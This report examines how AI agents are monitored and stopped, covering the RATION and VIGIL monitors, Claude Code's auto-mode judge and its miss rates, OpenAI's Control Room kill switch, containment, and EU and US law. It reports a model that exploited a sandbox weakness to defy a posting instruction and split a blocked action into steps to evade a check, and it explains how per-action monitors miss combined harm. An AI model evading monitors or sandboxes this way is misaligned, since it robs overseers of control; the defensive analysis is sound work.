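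RATION refuses a call that breaks one of the user's limits or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would take a total past its threshold, RATION holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises that threshold by half. If the threshold starts at 10 calls, RATION intervenes when the agent tries to exceed 10, 15, 22, 33 and so on, so an agent that persisted could make 100 calls after only six interruptions. The thresholds are therefore soft blocks, which the agent itself can override. EU rules require trading firms to use a stricter control, an execution throttle that, once triggered, keeps the algorithm off until a person restarts it.

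A softer response makes sense here because refusing all further calls whenever a task exceeds a threshold would stop a lot of legitimate work. If new tasks resemble the old ones, about 5% will exceed each threshold, and between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one of the three.

Du and colleagues tested RATION mainly against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads. On the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Under attack, agents also completed slightly more of their users' tasks with the monitor than without it.

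The researchers then added the controls one at a time. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, limits taken from the user's request cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the tool list lowered it to 5.9%, and adding thresholds on totals, based on past behaviour, lowered it to 1.4%. But the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, and in the telecoms part of the hardest benchmark they did not change the attack success rate. Most of the protection thus came from limits the user had stated, and the evidence for the thresholds is mixed.

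In a smaller test with no attacker, agents asked for a web page that did not exist, and 83.3% of unmonitored runs included unsafe behaviour, such as trying addresses the user had not mentioned. RATION reduced this to zero, and the best alternative reduced it to 25%. The published percentages are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that the test had few runs. Totals also offer little protection against a single harmful action, such as one call that deletes a database.

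### A second model as judge

Many requests contain no clear rule or number. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally handled these by asking the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these approval prompts and tended to stop reading them closely. In "auto mode", a second language model decides instead of the user.

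This judge does not check file reads or searches. It also does not check edits in the project folder, because users can review those through version control (software that keeps earlier versions). It checks most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a capable model may use them to mislead the judge. It also removes the results of tool calls because planted instructions usually arrive there. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the judge therefore cannot tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

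In Anthropic's tests of other input combinations, adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the judge worse at recognising unauthorised actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the judge then blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it did not have the messages in which users had authorised them.

The judge treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tries to delete branches from a shared server. The judge blocks the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

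Each decision takes up to two passes. In the first, the judge gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

| Test | Number of actions | Error rate after first pass | Error rate after both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
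| Artificial data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for catching divergences, but also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

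When Anthropic's judge refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in a person, and if no person is available the program ends. When one agent delegates work to another, the judge also examines the task before the first agent hands it over. The second agent receives the task as if from a user, so a judge that saw only the second agent's session would treat the task as authorised.

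Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares how often auto mode's judge and people block dangerous commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

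This is good evidence that people approve requests by habit, though the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, but it still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Other tests produced very different error rates. On artificial attacks written by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and left the user's permission ambiguous. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%, and blocked about 20% of the authorised ones. The stress test used deliberately difficult cases, so it does not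 contradict the 17%. It does show that the judge's performance depends heavily on how clearly the user has stated what is allowed, so no single miss rate describes it.

### How many alarms would be real

An operator also needs to know what share of the alarms would be real, and this depends on how rare unauthorised actions are. Suppose agents submit a million actions to Anthropic's judge and 100 of them are unauthorised. With a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%,

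$$\text{true alarms} = 100 \times 0.83 = 83$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 999{,}900 \times 0.004 \approx 4{,}000$$

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{83}{4{,}083} \approx 2\%$$

The judge would miss the other 17 unauthorised actions. The first pass alone would catch about 93 but raise some 85,000 false alarms. Adding the second pass removes about 81,000 of those false alarms but misses ten more unauthorised actions. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, almost fifty times lower than the published rate. The rate of 100 unauthorised actions in a million is an assumption, and a busier or less reliable agent would change the result.

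If a person spent two minutes on each of the 4,083 alarms, the review would take 136 hours, and 49 out of 50 alarms would be false. Reviewers would probably soon dismiss them by habit, as Claude Code's users did. Auto mode avoids most of this work because a false alarm usually only means that the agent has to try again.

A series of refusals is much stronger evidence than one. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be $0.004^3$, or about 1 in 16 million. They are probably not fully independent, since an agent may retry a legitimate action that the judge wrongly refuses each time, but it is still sensible to involve a person after three refusals in a row.

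VIGIL's error rates are also per run, so the same arithmetic applies. In its main test, about nine in ten alarms were real, but nearly half of the runs broke a rule. If only 100 of 10,000 runs broke a rule, VIGIL would catch about 96 of them and flag 990 compliant runs, so about 9% of its alarms would be real.

### When each step looks acceptable

Error rates for single actions leave out departures that appear only across a sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model departed from its instructions in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed.

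In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the project's public instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the restriction. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security check blocked its first attempt, it rearranged the attempt so that no single step would trigger the check.

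A monitor that checks each action separately can miss harm caused by a combination of actions. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a project folder, compress the folder, and send it to an outside contractor who is entitled to the project files. The agent may have permission to copy, compress and send files, but together these actions disclose the customer list. To detect this, the monitor has to keep a record of what the agent put in the folder.

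OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a user's limit or a safety restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and may let the session continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions.

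OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. It gives no catch rate, number of cases or false alarm rate. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same action again.

The severity ratings are also open to question. In one case rated low-severity, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and so did not execute. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the following weeks, but a few weeks of limited use provides little evidence about rare failures.

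A monitor that follows a sequence also has to combine uncertain judgements. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider a rule against sending an outside service any text that depends on a message about a protected company. A classifier puts the probability that one message concerns the company at 0.45, and the probability for a second message at 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, both pass. But the agent's text draws on both messages, so the relevant question is whether at least one of them concerns the company. If the two judgements are independent, the probability is

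$$1 - (1-0.45)(1-0.25) \approx 0.59$$

which is over the threshold. The judgements may be related, however, since both could depend on the same ambiguous code name. Without any assumption about how they are related, the probability could be as low as 0.45 or as high as 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an upper limit, so their calculation does not understate the risk if the individual probabilities are sound. In exchange, the monitor refuses some calls that an exact calculation would allow.

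### Judging before or after the action

Checking each action before it happens makes the agent wait. In Li and colleagues' tests, VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run, including 4.05 seconds to translate the written rules. An operator could translate the rules once and store the result. The check itself took 0.27 seconds, so checking a million actions would add 75 hours of waiting across all the agents. The delay matters little for an agent that works for hours on one task, but it could matter for one that has to answer a customer immediately.

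A monitor that judges actions after the agent takes them does not delay the agent, and it can consider what the action did and what the agent did next. But it prevents harm only if someone can reverse the action or stop the steps that follow. A programmer, for example, can restore an earlier version of a file. A company that has exposed a password can replace it but cannot undo what an intruder did in the meantime.

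A monitor that reviews sequences of actions often has to intervene partway through, because a pattern may become visible only after several steps. Stopping the agent at that point prevents further steps but does not undo the earlier ones. It therefore makes sense to combine the two approaches by checking any action the operator cannot reverse before it happens and reviewing the whole sequence later. Auto mode partly follows this logic by letting edits in the project folder through and sending most commands to the judge.

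### Where to spend the effort

Monitoring every agent equally would be expensive. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) lists the costs of storing detailed logs, running software to detect problems, and paying experts to review the alarms. RATION increased total text processing by about a third in its telecoms tests, even though it uses a language model only at the start of a task. Better design can lower these costs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of a separate filter for harmful outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged.

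Partnership on AI has proposed three criteria for deciding which agents to monitor most closely: stakes, reversibility and affordances. Srikumar, who leads the organisation's AI safety programme, and Nguyen also argue for matching monitoring to risk. They say that engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor, and that an agent summarising meeting notes needs less attention than one running compliance checks on loan applications. The table applies the three criteria to invented agents.

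| Agent | Stakes | Reversible? | Affordances | Possible monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises meeting notes | Low | Yes | Reads one folder | Review of a sample |
| Edits a program's code | Moderate | Yes, through version control | Edits one folder | Review after each task |
| Pays invoices | High | Often not | Moves money | Hard limits and a check before each payment |
| Manages a company's servers | High | Partly | Runs any command | Checks before risky commands and review of the whole sequence |

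The proposal is a way to set priorities, so its value depends on judging the risks correctly. An agent's official task can be a poor guide to its risk. The agents that later broke into Hugging Face began by leaving notes on a software package server, which few operators would have ranked as high-stakes. It is safer to rank an agent by everything its tools and passwords let it reach.

### Vague instructions and unmonitored traffic

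A monitor cannot reliably check an action against an instruction that does not settle what is allowed. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), which mapped 262 papers on testing AI agents and similar systems, points out that goals such as "use tools safely" are incomplete and depend on context, so a tester cannot list in advance every result that would satisfy them. A monitor has the same difficulty while the agent is working. The agent can do little if the monitor refuses everything the instruction leaves open, but a monitor that allows anything related to the goal will miss the kind of unauthorised action that Anthropic's judge missed.

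Asking the user to approve a plan may work better than asking about each action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of that difference may arise because plans contain more to disagree with, but users still seem to give real thought to plans. An approved plan also gives a monitor a more specific instruction to compare with later actions.

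Even a good monitor can only check the actions it receives. OpenAI has a separate system that monitors the agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the system reads the full conversation, including the model's reasoning and the results of tool calls, and OpenAI said less than 0.1% of traffic falls outside its coverage.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later estimated a much larger gap in monitoring than OpenAI had. The groups, which had also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, examined the monitoring system in a pilot audit between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a more powerful model was eligible for monitoring. Their figure and OpenAI's may not cover the same traffic, so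 the difference does not prove that OpenAI's figure was wrong at the time.

A monitor can miss departures even in the traffic it covers. If it catches 83% of the unauthorised actions it checks, the rate in Anthropic's test, and covers 75% to 94% of traffic, it would catch 62% to 78% of all unauthorised actions. This assumes that such actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. The share caught would be lower if they were more common in unusual setups that the monitor did not cover.

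The audit also found weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected safeguards in use, but the auditors have not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the auditors assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding it during the audit. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the auditors reached their estimate or what share of traffic the system covers now.

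## Halting an AI agent: kill switches, containment and the law

When a monitor reports that an AI agent has departed from its task, a person or another system still has to stop the agent. A trading firm can withdraw all its open orders with one decision, but an agent has several parts, which may be on different computers: the model that writes the tool calls, the program that carries them out, the passwords and keys for the services it uses, and a network connection. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems have "no single plug to pull" for this reason, and that companies are building layers of defences instead. An operator who cuts off one part needs to know what can continue without it.

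### What each cut leaves running

| What the operator cuts | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New decisions and tool calls | Scripts the agent has already started |
| The running process | The program that carries out tool calls | Jobs on other machines, other copies of the agent |
| Credentials | New logins with those credentials | Open sessions, access through other credentials |
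| Network access | Contact with systems outside the boundary | Work inside the boundary, jobs already started outside it |

Suppose an agent starts a script on a remote server that deletes 10,000 folders, one per second. After a minute, the operator notices and cuts off the model's output. The script no longer needs the model, so it runs for another two and three-quarter hours. Ending the agent's process doesn't help, because the script is running on a different machine. Revoking the agent's password may not help either if the server checked it only at login. The operator has to end the script on the server.

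A halted agent can also start again. ServiceNow, a business software company, documents stopping a running agent and preventing its next run as separate steps. An administrator first stops the current run, then deactivates either the agent or the trigger that launches it. If an administrator stops an agent at midnight but leaves a 2 a.m. trigger active, the agent will run again two hours later.

Expiring credentials can cut off an agent's access even if nobody has noticed a problem. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent its own identity, permissions for its specific task, and short-lived credentials. If a credential lasts 15 minutes, the agent cannot renew it itself, and the service enforces the expiry during open sessions, an agent that departs from its instructions can use the credential for at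 most 15 minutes, however long it takes to detect the problem, decide to intervene and stop the agent. But a short-lived credential can also interrupt a legitimate four-hour task, so something outside the agent has to approve renewals.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* names Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the firms that have developed kill switches or other controls for AI agents. CrowdStrike's kill switch acts after an agent has become a problem, while Microsoft limits an agent's permissions to its task, which reduces what it can reach before a problem occurs. On 28 September Nvidia launched Sentry, which according to IT Brew is designed to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries. A buyer would also need to know how quickly each product works and what it leaves running.

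### How OpenAI's Control Room stops a job

In September 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that it was building automated shutdown capabilities, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reported. On 9 November it announced a system that was already in use. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks all the research jobs in which a model produces output, and can cut off that output. These jobs include training experiments, evaluations and data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the procedure, which in condensed form is:

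1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room and links the job to an approved *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. Whenever the job needs output, its code sends the identifier with the request to an *inference engine*, which runs the model.
4. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and then produces the output.
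5. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
6. At the next check Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

Software alone can issue the order in step 5. A second model monitors the training of all OpenAI's most advanced models and can signal Control Room to stop a job, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

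OpenAI put the check in the engines because it could not rely on the research code. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, the company reasoned that many teams write that code and change it often, whereas every request passes through a small number of uniform routes in the engines. Stopping a faulty job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code, which keeps running after the stop but can get no more output from the model.

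Control Room would prevent the model behind the deletion script described above from issuing another command, but the script would continue unless the operator also ended it. The job's code also requests its own identifier, so an effective stop has to prevent the same code from registering again under a new one.

If Control Room itself fails, or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. Engineers call this *failing closed*. It prevents an agent from escaping by disabling Control Room, since that would also cut off the agent. It does not protect against someone who takes over Control Room and makes it approve stopped jobs. It also means that one fault can halt all of the research, which OpenAI can accept more easily than a hospital could if its systems depended on the model. The Insider reports that in November this arrangement already covered research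 on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI expected to extend it to the rest within days.

Control Room covers research, not the models that customers use. Raj reports that OpenAI's infrastructure for customers is more centralised and already has tools for taking a model out of service. An engine run outside the system would bypass its permission check, so OpenAI also checks continually for models running that way.

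### What the 35 seconds cover

OpenAI says that within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving a stop order, the job can make no further progress. The delay comes from a *cache*, a temporary store of permissions that lets engines handle requests without checking each one with Control Room. If an engine handles 200 requests a second for a job, storing the permission for 35 seconds reduces the number of checks in that time from 7,000 to one.

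The price is that an engine can act on a permission that Control Room has since withdrawn. Suppose that the cache accounts for the whole delay, and that an engine renews its permission 5 seconds before the stop order arrives. It can then produce output for another 30 seconds. For a single engine and a stop order at a random moment, the average delay would be 17.5 seconds. If a job uses $n$ engines that renew at independent times, it stops completely only when the last permission expires, after an average of

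$$35 \times \frac{n}{n+1}\ \text{seconds}$$

With ten engines this is about 32 seconds. For a large job, the maximum is therefore close to the typical delay. This is a simple model, and the real cache may work differently. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

If 700 agents, about as many as took part in the Hugging Face break-in, each made one tool call every five seconds, they would make 4,900 calls in 35 seconds. Stopping the agents afterwards would not recall messages or stolen passwords they had already sent elsewhere.

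In the time budget, 35 seconds is only $T_{\text{stop}}$, and detecting the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Adding 35 seconds to those 18 minutes lengthens the total by about 3%. Eliminating the 35-second delay would make little difference in such a case, and would help most when a monitor triggers the stop without waiting for a person.

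The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has disclosed no independent results on how the system performs under different conditions. The company also has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

### Containment before an alarm

Containment limits what an agent can reach before anyone notices a problem. It can also give people more time to intervene, because an agent that has to break through several barriers takes longer to do harm outside them, and a monitor has a chance to detect each attempt.

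After the July break-in, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems with three kinds of barrier (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Sandboxes restrict what the model may do. Virtual machines, which imitate separate computers in software, isolate its work from the physical computer they run on. Network boundaries cut the whole group of machines off from the internet. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models only if they have no live internet access. According to The Insider, the models were offline when OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after the September incident.

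The company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, get past the barriers, or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a more demanding test than a checklist, since agents found the earlier weaknesses in much the same way. If no model escapes, the test shows only that those models did not find a way out in the time they had. OpenAI itself concluded from the events of July that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

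Containment is also harder to maintain once an agent has useful work to do. An agent that books travel needs the internet, and one that repairs a company's servers needs the passwords for them. OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI gives more weight to the model's own behaviour and to other controls in the surrounding system. The operator of a deployed agent therefore has fewer barriers in place and more connections to cut in an emergency.

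IT Brew raises the possibility that an agent may also try to disable the switch, and DW reports concerns that models may one day be sophisticated enough to bypass a kill switch. The usual defence is to keep the switch on systems that the agent cannot reach. OpenAI's agents controlled a shared package server for nine days before the company realised, so this defence has to cover every server that the agent and the switch both depend on.

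### When stopping the agent does harm

Halting an agent that is summarising notes does little harm, because someone can run the task again later. Halting does more harm when other people depend on the agent's work, and IT Brew warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services. If someone halts an agent that assigns ambulances, emergency calls will keep coming, so the operator needs a person or a simpler program ready to take over before anyone uses the switch.

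Halting one agent can leave others acting on its errors. Suppose one agent sets a shop's prices and another buys stock to match the expected demand. The operator halts the first agent just after it has mistakenly cut a price by 90%. The second agent, working correctly, responds to the rush of orders by buying more stock, which the shop sells at a loss. The halt did not reverse the price cut, so the operator has to restore the old price or pause sales of that product to stop the loss.

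A halt can also interrupt a change halfway. Many tasks pass through conditions that are acceptable for a few seconds but harmful if they last, such as a locked account, a service switched off for an update, or money that has left one account but not yet reached the next. Someone else then has to finish the change the agent started.

### A safe state for a database move

A worked case shows what a safe state requires. An agent has to move an online shop's order database from an old server to a new one, in five steps:

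1. It copies the existing orders to the new server, while the shop continues to use the old one.
2. It pauses new orders and copies those that arrived during step 1.
3. It switches the shop's ten web servers, one after another, to the new database.
4. It lets the shop take orders again.
5. It deletes the old database.

The effect of a halt depends on when it comes.

| Halt during | Condition of the shop | What has to happen next |
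|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Works normally on the old database | Delete or protect the partial copy |
| Step 2 | Takes no orders | Resume orders on the old database |
| Step 3 | Takes no orders, web servers divided between two databases | Return all ten to the old database, then resume |
| Step 4, once orders have resumed | Works on the new database | Keep the new database in use |
| Step 5 | Works on the new database, old one partly gone | Do not return to the old database |

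Step 3 is the most dangerous. Suppose the agent stops after switching four of the ten web servers, and an employee reopens the shop. If customers place 50 orders a minute, spread evenly over the web servers, 20 go to the new database and 30 to the old one each minute. After an hour, 1,200 orders are only in the new database and 1,800 are only in the old one, and the shop may have sold the same item twice.

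The shop is in a safe state when four conditions hold. To protect the data, one database must receive all new orders, and it must also contain every earlier order. For the halt to be complete, nothing the agent started can still be able to change either database. Finally, a record that the agent could not alter must show staff which step the move had reached, so that they can continue without guessing.

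Cutting off the agent does not create these conditions, so the operator needs a recovery procedure, preferably an ordinary program that does not depend on the model. The procedure first revokes the agent's access to both databases, closes any open sessions and ends the agent's scripts, which could otherwise undo the repair. It then reads the record of progress. If no orders have reached the new database, it returns every web server to the old one and resumes sales. If some have, it keeps the new database in use, because the old one lacks those orders. Finally, it places a test order through each web server.

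The recovery program, which cleans up after the agent, needs its own credentials. If it shared the agent's, revoking them would lock out both.

This procedure assumes that the agent copied the orders correctly. If it changed some of them, the operator can remove the errors by returning to the old database, but only until the shop takes new orders on the new one. The operator should therefore have a separate program compare the two databases before step 3. Step 5 needs its own approval, preferably some days later, because no recovery program can restore the old database once the last copy is gone.

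If the operator wants to stop a well-behaved agent because plans have changed, waiting a minute for it to finish step 4 avoids the repair. If the agent is ignoring its instructions, or an attacker is directing it, the operator can't count on it to finish the step properly, and it is safer to halt it immediately and then run the recovery program. The operator can test both approaches by halting a trial move at every step and checking the four conditions each time.

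### Who holds the switch, and when it acts alone

The shop in this example may not control the model behind its agent. The technology writer Alex Goryachev points out that a company running agents on another firm's model can shut down only its own integration, so he advises settling the vendor's responsibility for shutdowns before signing a contract. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should be responsible.

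The customer knows what its agent is doing and can tell whether stopping it would be harmless or would leave a database switchover half finished. It can also halt one agent and leave the others running. The vendor may be the only one to see that agents at many customers are misbehaving in the same way. But a vendor that withdraws a model stops every agent that depends on it, at whatever step each has reached. It makes sense for the customer to control the switch for its own agents and for the vendor to keep a wider one for faults in the model, giving customers as much warning as the danger allows before using it.

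Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells software for tracking agents, doubts that anyone could hold a universal kill switch. He told IT Brew that building one would be like trying to shut down the internet globally, and recommends that companies control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests that a company list all its agents and divide them into small groups, each with its own identity and access that the company can revoke. Halting a small group also disrupts less of the company's work.

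As in trading, the main reason to halt an agent automatically is speed, and the main reason not to is the risk of false alarms. At the error rates in the previous section's example, about 49 of every 50 alarms would be false. A person can also decide wrongly, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June. But an attacker who learned what triggers an automatic halt could set one off to stop a company's agents.

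The harm from a false alarm depends on the agent's current step. During step 1 of the database move, an unnecessary halt wastes some copying. During step 3, it closes the shop. An operator could let the monitor halt the agent automatically in step 1, but in step 3 only if the recovery program is ready to run. Before the deletion in step 5, the agent could wait for a person to approve it, since the delay would do almost no harm and a wrong deletion could destroy all the data.

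OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model pauses the session automatically and lets the user decide whether to continue. Its weakness is that the user wants the task finished and may treat a correct alarm as a nuisance. For serious alarms, it would be safer to leave that decision to someone who is not waiting for the result.

### What the law requires

The most explicit legal rule on halting an AI system is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that human overseers can monitor their operation, detect anomalies, and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The article sets no time limit for detecting an anomaly or stopping the system, and it leaves the designer to decide what counts as a safe state.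 An agent that moves a shop's database would usually fall outside the article, because that is not a listed high-risk use.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

A separate power covers general-purpose models, which most agents run on. Alex Goryachev notes that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request measures from the providers of these models, up to restricting a model or withdrawing it from the EU market. This power can take a dangerous product off sale, but it would be far too slow to interrupt an agent in the middle of a task.

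In the United States, the main proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. It would require the developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In early September the bill was with the House Committee on Homeland Security.

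According to a report on the website of Ted Lieu's office, the Secretary's power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", the bill's term for a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The report describes the power as aimed at models that put human life or the economy at risk. Such a scenario differs from a simple departure from instructions because the test is what the developer intended, although the instructions often come from a customer, and because the danger has to be large. An agent that wipes one company's database against its orders would probably not qualify.

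A power to order a shutdown also depends on someone detecting the problem and telling the government. In July, OpenAI did not connect the agents with the attack until a week after they had left Hugging Face's systems. An order at that point could have stopped later tests, but not the break-in. The duty to be able to halt a system would not have prevented the break-in either, because OpenAI could already end the runs at any time but did not know what the agents were doing.

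Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for a log of the hack, but the company's September letter described its new safeguards and did not include the log. Representative Greg Casar, one of the lawmakers who had requested it, called the company's unwillingness to provide it "deeply concerning", Deccan Chronicle reports. Without such records, an official could hardly judge whether a shutdown order was justified or whether the company had carried it out.

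A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems, according to IT Brew. The button's value would again depend on how soon someone knew to press it.

Existing American commitments are weaker. DW reports that a commitment on models before their release is voluntary, does not require a kill switch, and would not have stopped a model still in testing, as OpenAI's models were in July. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a voluntary guide on responding to incidents with AI agents. It does not require companies to detect misbehaving agents or to be able to stop them.
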